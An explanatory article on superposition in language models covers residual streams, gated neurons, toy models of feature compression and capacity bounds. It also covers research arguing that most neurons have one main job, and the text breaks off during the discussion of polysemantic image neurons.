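# How language models spread features across neurons: superposition and the comparison with associative memory

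## Neurons, features and the vectors they share

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of short pieces, or tokens, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design in which a stack of layers repeatedly updates a list of numbers for each token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. One difficulty is that a model appears to handle far more concepts (people, places, points of grammar, idioms in dozens of languages) than it has neurons, the small units that do much of the computing. According to one account, superposition, each concept is a direction running across many shared neurons, and the directions overlap a little. In a rival account, which researchers at the company Goodfire argued for with renewed force in late 2026, most neurons have one main role.

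Both accounts can be compared with an older technology, associative memory, which returns a stored item when given a related or partial cue. Ordinary computer memory needs an address instead. In the versions relevant here, the cue is a vector called the key, and the system should return another vector called the value.

### One token through one layer

Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, makes a convenient specimen. For every token position it keeps a running vector of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, which the model copies from a table with one entry per token in its vocabulary. Then each of 36 layers adds to it twice:

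$$r' = r + \text{Attn}(r), \qquad r'' = r' + \text{MLP}(r').$$

Attention moves information between positions. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" contains no information about France until an attention head copies some from the "France" token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for each candidate next token.

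The formula is simplified. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a one-line version and lists what it leaves out, including the normalization step that rescales the vector before each component reads it. The additive structure is real, though. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one layer adds until another layer cancels it.

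The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Elhage and colleagues noted that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below already contain 100 neurons for every dimension. In Qwen3-8B, the ratio is three per layer. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, a site that catalogues all of the model's neurons, lists 12,288 in each layer and 442,368 in total.

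### What one neuron adds

A neuron here always means one hidden unit of an MLP layer. It outputs a single number, its activation, after a nonlinearity (a function whose graph is not a straight line). It also has a fixed output vector, as long as the stream. The MLP's whole contribution is a sum over its neurons, leaving aside constant terms:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w^{\text{out}}_i.$$

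In this sum $x$ is the normalized stream, $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w^{\text{out}}_i$ is its output vector, one column of a matrix called the down projection. Training settles the output vectors, and afterwards only the activations change from token to token. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. (A steering vector is one that researchers add to the stream by hand to change a model's behaviour.)

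The Neuron Persona Library added or subtracted each neuron's output vector in Qwen3-8B, then asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. The changes were very large, up to 1.25 times the typical length of the stream vector, so the result shows what later layers do with such a vector and is little evidence of what the neuron does in normal operation.

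How does a neuron get its activation? In the simplest design, $a = \text{ReLU}(w^{\text{in}} \cdot x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a neuron is either off or adding. Llama, Qwen and OLMo models use a gated design, SwiGLU, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write out for a single neuron. It has two reading vectors, a gate and an input:

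$$a = \text{Swish}(w^{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w^{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Swish is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. So the gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, while the input sets the size and sign of the activation. With a gate reading of 3 and an input reading of 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the input reading is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector. With the gate at −3 and the input at 2, the activation is only about −0.3. It isn't zero because Swish dips slightly below zero, and Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this dip is not negligible.

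They also point out that reversing both the input vector and the output vector gives a neuron with identical behaviour. Which sign counts as "positive" is therefore arbitrary, but the two signs are still different events with opposite effects. For this reason, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) counted "neuron poles", taking each sign of a neuron's activation separately.

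*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds *minus* its output vector. This promotes the token "John" in two unrelated settings: prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and prompts about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron seems to mix unrelated topics if judged by its inputs, even though its output has a clear effect. Much of the later disagreement is about whether to interpret neurons by their inputs or their outputs.

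### Local codes, distributed codes and features

The simplest arrangement would be a local code, with one unit per concept. In a distributed code, each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart set out this contrast in 1986, in a chapter of the book that launched the connectionist revival. Four neurons can represent four concepts under a local code, or six if each concept is a pair of neurons. But the paired code can become ambiguous when several concepts are present at once. Activating the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} together turns on all four neurons, and so does activating {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

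In the same collection, Paul Smolensky treated the patterns as an alternative set of coordinates for describing a network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit Smolensky with the idea that a network's concepts need not correspond to individual neurons.

Interpretability researchers now speak of features more than concepts. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents and uses, though no definition satisfies everyone. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and was written with one of them in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron. This is a slightly odd choice for the paper that made superposition famous, because it implies that each feature has its own neuron by default and that features share neurons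 only when there are too few.

The same paper states the linear representation hypothesis: features are directions in activation space that add together and scale with intensity. If features with directions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are present at strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the activation vector is

$$x = s_1 f_1 + s_2 f_2 + \dots$$

A familiar example is word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Only the last step, from features to vector, has to be linear. Earlier steps, such as detecting sarcasm in a sentence, can take any amount of nonlinear computation.

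Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later decided that this wording combined two claims. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he separated the claim that features add and scale from the claim that each feature is one-dimensional. Days of the week might lie along a loop, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, and a loop needs at least two dimensions. Such a feature could still add to other features and scale with intensity, and most existing methods would still work. Olah wrote that if features did not add and scale, researchers would have to start over.

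A polysemantic neuron responds to, or contributes, several seemingly unrelated things. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on what one treats as a single concept.

Sparsity means that only a few of many possible features or neurons are active at once. For features, this is mostly an assumption about text, for example that few tokens relate to the Titanic. For neurons, researchers can approximate sparsity by setting weak activations to zero and measuring how much the model's loss, its prediction error, rises. Tigges and colleagues did this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that selects a few blocks of neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests 23 open models, allowing the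 same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model must keep for each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increases, but the number it must keep grows about twentyfold.

### Why neurons have special axes and the stream does not

A basis, meaning a choice of axes for a vector space, is privileged when something about the architecture makes those axes special. Neurons have a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), they output (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The output therefore depends on which axes ReLU is applied along.

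The residual stream has no privileged basis. If we rotate everything that the embedding table and the layers write to it, and apply the opposite rotation wherever a matrix reads from it, the two rotations cancel. The model computes the same function even though all 4,096 coordinates have changed, so the architecture gives no reason for a given coordinate, such as 1,207, to mean anything in particular. Neurons do have a privileged basis, which makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron represents but doesn't guarantee that features will line up with neurons.

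The residual stream has no privileged basis as a matter of architecture, but trained models can develop one. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, started from Tim Dettmers's observation that a few stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. They substituted a normalization step that ignores the choice of axes, rotated a trained model at random, and saw almost no change in its loss. Then they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, and the outsized coordinates vanished from the stream. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each parameter separately and so depends on the axes. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supported this explanation by training a model of 12 million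 parameters with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, after which the outsized coordinates did not appear. These coordinates are still present in the models people use, and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the stream's geometry organizes around them in every model it tests.

Mixing up the two kinds of axes has caused practical problems. An MLP's activations are one number per neuron, whereas its output is a vector in the residual stream's coordinates. Arora and colleagues observed that earlier comparisons of "neurons" with learned features had used the outputs as the baseline. When they looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, the set was about 100 times smaller with activations than with outputs. They suspect the privileged basis is the reason.

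### Reading a feature with a dot product

To measure how strongly a feature is present, a neuron (or a researcher) takes a dot product, multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. For directions of length 1, a dot product of 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. Reading the first feature out of the sum above gives

$$f_1 \cdot x = s_1 + s_2\,(f_1 \cdot f_2) + s_3\,(f_1 \cdot f_3) + \dots$$

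The first term is the answer, and the rest is interference. The interference would be zero if the directions were all perpendicular to each other, but a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ such directions.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that the unit vector $f_1$ lies along the first one, the dot product $f_1 \cdot f_2$ is the first coordinate of $f_2$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $f_2$ add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square has the same average, $1/d$. A typical overlap is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 100$ that is 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. For $d = 4{,}096$ it is 1/64, or about 0.016, an angle of roughly 89 degrees. Large overlaps also become much rarer as $d$ grows. In 100 dimensions, about a third of random pairs overlap by more than 0.1. Among 100,000 random directions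 in 4,096 dimensions, which make about five billion pairs, we would expect fewer than one pair to overlap that much.

Small errors add up. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, leaving a typical total error of $\sqrt{k/d}$. In 4,096 dimensions, 40 active features produce an error of about 0.1 against a signal of 1, which is tolerable. With 4,000 active, the error is as large as the signal. Inactive features add nothing to the error, however many the model represents, which is why arguments for superposition depend so heavily on sparsity. A nonlinearity with a threshold can also clip small errors to zero, as happens in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Real feature directions are not random. Training may push apart features that often occur together, or leave related ones pointing in similar directions.

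### Two things called superposition

In feature superposition, a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. In weight superposition, a single weight matrix stores many associations or circuits as a sum. People easily confuse the two, but either can occur without the other.

In Qwen3-8B's embedding table, features overlap without sharing weights. The table holds about 150,000 token vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular, but each token has its own row of parameters. Features can also share weights without overlapping, as in a matrix built by adding up 4,096 key-value associations whose keys are all perpendicular to one another and whose values are too. Every entry of the matrix mixes contributions from many associations, but each key retrieves its value without interference,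 and neither the keys nor the values outnumber the dimensions of their space.

Neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature, without superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reserves "superposition" for linearly representing more features than the activations have dimensions. For example, two neurons can represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons then respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the two features fit into two dimensions.

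Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because the stream has a much greater need for compression. In Qwen3-8B, for example, even if each of the 442,368 neurons had one clear function and its own output vector, those vectors would have to share 4,096 dimensions, and the great majority would overlap.

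## The case that features outnumber the neurons that carry them

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues state the superposition hypothesis as the idea that real networks are in some sense "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the imagined larger network, every feature has its own neuron. The real network has too few neurons for that, so they have to be polysemantic.

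Most of these ideas are older. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field rebuilt patches of natural images as sums of a few elements from a large learned dictionary, a technique called sparse coding. In 2006 David Donoho, and separately Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, published the founding results of compressed sensing, the theory of when one can recover a sparse list of numbers from far fewer measurements than the list has entries. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied similar ideas to language in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). They treated the embedding of an ambiguous word as a sum of a few "discourse atoms" from a shared set. For "tie", the most important atoms lie close to words about clothing and words about competition records, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues recount in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*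 (2026).

What was missing was a network in which anyone could watch superposition appear and check it against the true features.

### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the true features of text, so Elhage and colleagues made up their data. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$. The same matrix, transposed, then tries to restore the list with the help of a bias $b$ and a ReLU:

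$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$. In the product $W^\top W$, the diagonal entries determine how strongly the output reproduces each feature, and the off-diagonal entries are the dot products between different features' directions, called interference. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the average of $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

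Without the ReLU there is no superposition. In that case the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network, an extra feature never lowers the first sum enough to offset the rise in the second, so the network does best by keeping the $m$ most important features, one per dimension, and dropping the rest.

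The ReLU removes some of the interference. When a single feature is active, any feature pointing away from it gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero, the correct answer. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU zero out small positive readings too. Interference becomes hard to remove only when several features are active at once, which is rare when features are sparse.

Elhage and colleagues trained the network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

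### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features, each either off (0) or on (1), and one dimension to hold them, with $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$. Then $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

| Active | $x$ | $h$ | $x'$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second | (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
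| Both | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

A single active feature is reconstructed exactly. Two active features cancel, so the network gives the same output as when neither is active. If each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, the expected error is $2p^2$. Giving the first feature the whole dimension and ignoring the second, $W = (1, 0)$, produces an error of 1 whenever the second is active, or $p$ on average. At $p = 0.05$, the expected error is 0.005 when the features share the dimension and 0.05 when the first has it to itself, ten times as much. The two errors are equal when $2p^2 = p$, at $p = 1/2$.

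That comparison is a little unfair to the dedicated arrangement, which could at least guess. The best constant guess for a dropped on-off feature is its average value, $p$. This lowers the cost from $p$ to $p(1-p)$, or 0.0475 in the example, and moves the break-even point to $p = 1/3$. But the shared arrangement can be tuned too. If both biases are a small positive number $\beta$ and both weights have length $\sqrt{1-\beta}$, single features still come back exactly, and the best choice of $\beta$ brings the error down to

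$$\frac{2p^2(1-p)^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

This is below $p(1-p)$ for every $p$ under 1/2, so the break-even point returns to 1/2. For rare features this tuning matters little, because the benefit of an extra feature is proportional to $p$ and the loss from sharing is proportional to $p^2$. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use the same comparison to show that, for rare independent features, an arrangement with no superposition is never the best.

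The best strategy also depends on how important each feature is. Suppose the biases are again zero, the first feature has importance 1, and the second has importance $I$. Sharing now gives a loss of $(1+I)p^2$, dropping the second feature gives $Ip$, and dropping the first gives $p$. If the second feature matters a tenth as much as the first, sharing gives the lowest loss only when $p$ is below 1/11. Above that, dropping the second feature is better. The best strategy therefore switches abruptly where two loss curves cross.

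Elhage and colleagues found this jump in trained networks as well as in theory. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the chance of each feature being active from 100% down to 1%, and trained ten networks at every setting. The plane of settings divided into three regions, in which the second feature was missing, shared the dimension, or had it to itself. They call this a phase change, by analogy with ice melting. In their simplified mathematical version, the slope of the lowest achievable loss changes abruptly at the boundary, which physicists call a first-order transition.

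### Pairs, pentagons and fractions of a dimension

With more room the arrangements become geometric. To measure them, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature, roughly the share of a dimension that it has to itself. If $u_i$ is the direction $W_i$ scaled to length 1, then

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{(u_i \cdot W_1)^2 + (u_i \cdot W_2)^2 + \dots + (u_i \cdot W_n)^2}.$$

The denominator sums over all $n$ features, including feature $i$ itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has $D = 1$. Each feature in an opposite pair has $D = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$.

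They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The dimensionalities clustered at particular fractions instead of falling smoothly: 3/4 for features at the corners of a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for a pair, 2/5 for a pentagon, and 3/8 for a twisted cube called a square antiprism. Opposite pairs were stable over a wide range of sparsity. Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel each other settle on a sphere. The 30-dimensional space held many such shapes, each in its own few dimensions and perpendicular to the rest, so each feature interfered with only a few others.

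Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours to show how two dimensions can hold three features. They place red, green and blue at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. Every mixture of at most two colours has its own point, so the code is readable if the features are sparse enough that all three are never present at once. When all three are present, different mixtures can share a point. For example, a dark red, with red at 1/3 and nothing else, lands on the same point as a salmon with red at 1 and the others at 2/3.

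Elhage and colleagues themselves suspected that the polytopes were partly a quirk of the toy model. The arrangement also changes easily. When they took five equal features in a pentagon and made one of them rarer, the pentagon stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model left it out and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

Guo and colleagues trained the same model on a larger scale, with 10,000 features of which 50 were active on average, and could predict its behaviour without any polytopes, by treating the interference as random noise. Below a critical width, the features split into two groups, one with proper directions and one with almost none, even though all the features were equally common and equally important. Above it, every feature had a direction. At every width the network represented more features than it had dimensions. The critical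 width grows as

$$m^* \sim E \log\frac{n}{E},$$

with $E$ the average number of active features. It depends strongly on how many features are active at once and only weakly on how many exist. For 10,000 features and 50 active, the formula gives about 265 dimensions, times a constant of order one.

### How many directions fit

The number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit in $d$ dimensions grows exponentially with $d$, and the proof is short. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a version that starts from random vectors whose coordinates are all $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of $d$ coin flips, and the chance that it is larger than $\mu$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Among $m$ vectors there are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by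 more than $\mu$ is below $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. As long as this is less than 1, a suitable set must exist, which allows

$$m \approx e^{d\mu^2/4}.$$

For Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions with a permitted overlap of 0.1 and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ with an overlap of 0.2. The true maximum is higher in both cases because the proof gives a loose lower bound.

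When vectors greatly outnumber dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them must be at least about $1/\sqrt{d}$, a result known as the Welch bound. Random directions already have a typical overlap of about that size, so arranging the vectors carefully can reduce the largest overlaps but cannot make the typical overlap much smaller.

### Storing is easier than reading

Even with an exponential number of directions available, a feature is only useful if later layers can read it while other features are active. Garg and colleagues therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, which researchers had often treated as equivalent. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a single dot product recovers each feature's value to within some error $\epsilon$.

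The number of dimensions needed depends on how the features are read out. Suppose there are $m$ possible features, at most $k$ of them active. If any decoding procedure is allowed, results from compressed sensing show that around $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. The decoder searches all the feature lists that could have produced the vector and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. A transformer layer has no obvious way to run that search in one step. If each feature has to be read out with one dot product, Garg and colleagues proved that about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice and at least order $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ are necessary, so no arrangement can do much better. They also showed that adding a bias and an activation function to the dot product does not remove the need for these extra dimensions.

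If we leave out constants, a million features with 40 active at once need about 400 dimensions under the first formula and about 22,000 under the second. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

The square comes from requiring accurate readings on every possible input. In 4,096 dimensions with overlaps of 1/64, 40 active features could all shift a reading in the same direction, for a total error of 40/64, or about 0.63. Usually their signs are mixed, so the errors partly cancel and the total stays near 0.1. Keeping the worst-case error small requires $k$ to be well below $\sqrt{d}$, while keeping the typical error small only requires $k$ to be well below $d$.

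Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved both parts of this for the toy model's own readout, $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, with on-off features. For suitable directions, the readout identifies the active features with high probability when their number is up to order $d/\log n$, but it can guarantee success for every combination only up to order $\sqrt{d}$. One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, where the directions of every pair have a dot product of either $1/7$ or $-1/7$. With three features active, an inactive feature reads at most $3/7$ and an active one at least $5/7$, so a threshold between the two always works. With four active, both bounds are $4/7$, so no threshold can guarantee the right answer for every combination. The same arrangement can still recover some larger combinations, and they show a set of six active features that it identifies without a mistake.

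The typical case is probably the relevant one for a language model, since training optimizes average performance. Considering the typical case also explains how Guo and colleagues could find a critical width that matches the compressed-sensing formula even though their network has only a one-step readout. The worst case still matters for guarantees, because an adversary can look for inputs on which the interference adds up.

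The work of Garg and colleagues implies that the direction that represents a feature can differ from the direction that reads it out, which complicates interpretability. For perfect reading, the "cat" readout must be perpendicular to the "happy" representation, and the "happy" readout to the "cat" representation, but the two representations may be far from perpendicular to each other. In an extreme construction, all the representations point in almost the same direction, and each readout is nearly perpendicular to the representation of the feature it reads. Limiting the lengths of the vectors rules this out. The toy model uses $W$ both to represent features and to read them out, so the two directions are the same for each feature.

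### Loss, width and open models

So far, this shows only what networks could do. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tried to connect it to real language models by asking whether interference could cause scaling laws, the regular way in which a model's loss falls as the model grows.

Researchers used a version of the toy model in which some features are more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a term in training that shrinks weights. Only the most common features had directions under strong decay, while nearly all features had them under a reversed version that pushed each direction towards length 1.

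When superposition was weak, the loss came from the features the network had dropped, so it depended on how common those were. If the $i$-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls with width $m$ as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. For other frequency patterns it followed no power law at all. When superposition was strong, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency patterns. Overlaps have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{m}$, the squared error depends on their squares, and so doubling the width halves the loss. (Very uneven frequencies were an exception, with a faster fall.)

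Liu, Liu and Gore then studied four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$. They also fitted each model's loss as a constant plus a term proportional to $1/m^{a}$, where the constant represents uncertainty in language that no model can remove. The fitted exponent $a$ was 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla, the DeepMind models behind a well-known scaling law.

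The overlap result deserves less weight than the other finding because it is close to unavoidable. When 50,000 tokens are represented as vectors in $m$ dimensions, with $m$ in the low thousands, their average squared overlap is about $1/m$ even if the vectors are random, and the Welch bound prevents it from being much lower.

An exponent near 1 is more interesting, since the theory could have failed there. But wider models are also deeper, and Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that some of the loss must come from what the layers compute. Their explanation requires that part of the loss to shrink at a similar rate. Other theories also predict power laws, and one predicts $1/m$ as well, because extra neurons average out each other's noise. Tokens are also a poor stand-in for the features that the hypothesis is mostly about, such as sarcasm or the Titanic, and nobody knows how many of those features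 there are.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) showed that two networks with the same $n$ features can look very different on standard measures of similarity, scoring roughly $m/n$, when each network compresses the features at random into $m$ dimensions. Recovering the features first should restore the match. To test this in pretrained vision and language models, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. The match improved when they compared the autoencoders' outputs instead of raw activations. This result fits superposition, but its strength as evidence depends on how well the autoencoders recover the features.

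### When features come in groups

The toy model assumes that features are independent, but in text they are not. The word "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, and a passage in French is rarely also in Finnish.

The two-feature example shows how much this matters. Each feature is still on with probability $p$, and both are on with probability $q$. The opposite arrangement fails only when both are on, so its expected squared error is $2q$. If both features instead point the same way, with $W = (1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2})$, each output is the average of the two inputs. That is exactly right when both features are on and wrong by 1/2 in each output when only one is, so the expected squared error is $p - q$.

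With $p = 0.05$ and independent features, the loss is 0.005 for opposite directions and 0.0475 for a common direction. If the features always occur together, the loss is 0.1 for opposite directions and zero for the common direction. If they never occur together, opposite directions give zero loss. The two arrangements have equal loss when $q = p/3$, meaning that each feature is present in a third of the cases where the other is.

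Elhage and colleagues saw the same tendencies in training. Correlated features ended up perpendicular to each other when there was enough room, side by side when there was less, and merged into a single direction when there was less still. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions. One network had to fit two groups of ten correlated features into ten dimensions. Each group formed its own nearly perpendicular set, and almost all the overlaps were between groups. If real models do this, the features active in any one passage might barely interfere with each other, even with heavy superposition overall.

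Correlated inputs also make the arrangement of features less arbitrary. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), ten separately trained toy networks with uncorrelated inputs differed widely in which features overlapped, with a similarity of about 0.17. When correlations ran through the whole set of inputs, the similarity was between 0.80 and 0.92.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the invented features with words. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and the network had to compress that list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Interference was often useful in this setting. When "December" and "Christmas" were both present, "December" strengthened the signal for "Christmas", and in a passage containing all twelve months,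 their contributions nearly cancelled. The months lay in a circle, in calendar order, because neighbouring months appear together more often. Researchers had already found such circles in real language models, and the standard picture, in which features spread out to limit interference, does not explain them.

The clearest example is the word "Beatles", which the network partly stored and partly inferred from the other words in the passage. The network could hardly restore "Beatles" when given that word alone, but it did much better when given the whole passage. The other words improved the result in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles". When similar passages lacked the word, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading.

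Prieto and colleagues define superposition as features overlapping while remaining recoverable. They call it linear when a linear readout can restore the feature, and distinguish it from a kind that needs a nonlinearity. In a network with 800 dimensions, they counted 522 words in linear superposition, the most frequent ones, and 4,073 that needed a nonlinearity. The second group alone is about five times the number of dimensions, which supports the hypothesis that features outnumber dimensions. For tightly correlated words, though, a sceptic could reply that the data contain fewer independent features than words, and that the network represents those features. Ten words that always occur together, for example, would count as one feature.

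Weight decay is one example of how the conclusions depend on the data. Liu, Liu and Gore used independent features and found that weight decay reduced superposition by removing rare features. Prieto and colleagues used real word statistics and found that it made related words more likely to share directions, because sharing achieves the same accuracy with smaller weights.

### Features nobody handed over

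Researchers know the features in toy models because they put them there. With a real model, they have only the activation vectors, and many different dictionaries of directions could describe the same vectors.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions that distinguish one dictionary of features from its rivals. Suppose every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ feature directions, the matrix of directions is well behaved, and the data contain every combination of features. Then any rival dictionary that efficiently trades off its size against the length of its descriptions must sometimes use at least $2K$ features where the true one uses $K$. The paper compares this to deleting a word from an English dictionary, after which some situation takes twice as many words to describe. This gives some reassurance that features are real, but requiring every combination is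 a strong condition. Text does not meet it, and falls further short the more correlated the features are.

The basic toy model applies its ReLU to the restored list $x'$ and does nothing nonlinear to the compressed vector $h$. As a result, $h$ has no privileged basis, and in this respect it resembles the residual stream much more than an MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues also built toy networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which developed both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, depending on the sparsity and importance of the features. The counting arguments apply to any vector of $d$ numbers. They make it plausible that the residual stream carries far more than 4,096 features, but they are also compatible with the view of the 2026 critics of superposition that each MLP neuron has one main function.

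## The case that most neurons have one main job

In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah, then colleagues at OpenAI, found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition to interpretability research. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that they misread it, along with the other standard examples of superposition.

Cammarata contrasts two principles that might govern which things share a neuron. The first is that related things share one. A network with little room uses one neuron for all kinds of cars, which works because seeing one car has many of the same implications as seeing another. Superposition adds a second principle, that when neurons run out, unrelated things share one because they rarely interfere with each other. Many such groupings would work almost equally well, so a researcher who found that cars and dogs share a neuron would learn almost nothing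 about either. Before studying the network, researchers would have to train a second one, such as a sparse autoencoder, to approximate what the first would look like if unrelated things didn't share neurons. Cammarata thinks the first principle explains nearly everything, so researchers can study neurons directly. He doesn't claim that every neuron stands for exactly one concept, and he cares more about *why* things share a neuron than about how many do.

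### Cats, cars and dogs

The early evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In an image network, a neuron is a detector that the network applies at every position in the picture. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron, 4e:55, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They relied partly on feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and the researchers concluded that the neuron was not responding to anything these had in common.

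Neurons with several unrelated meanings make circuits hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five unrelated meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can consider separately.

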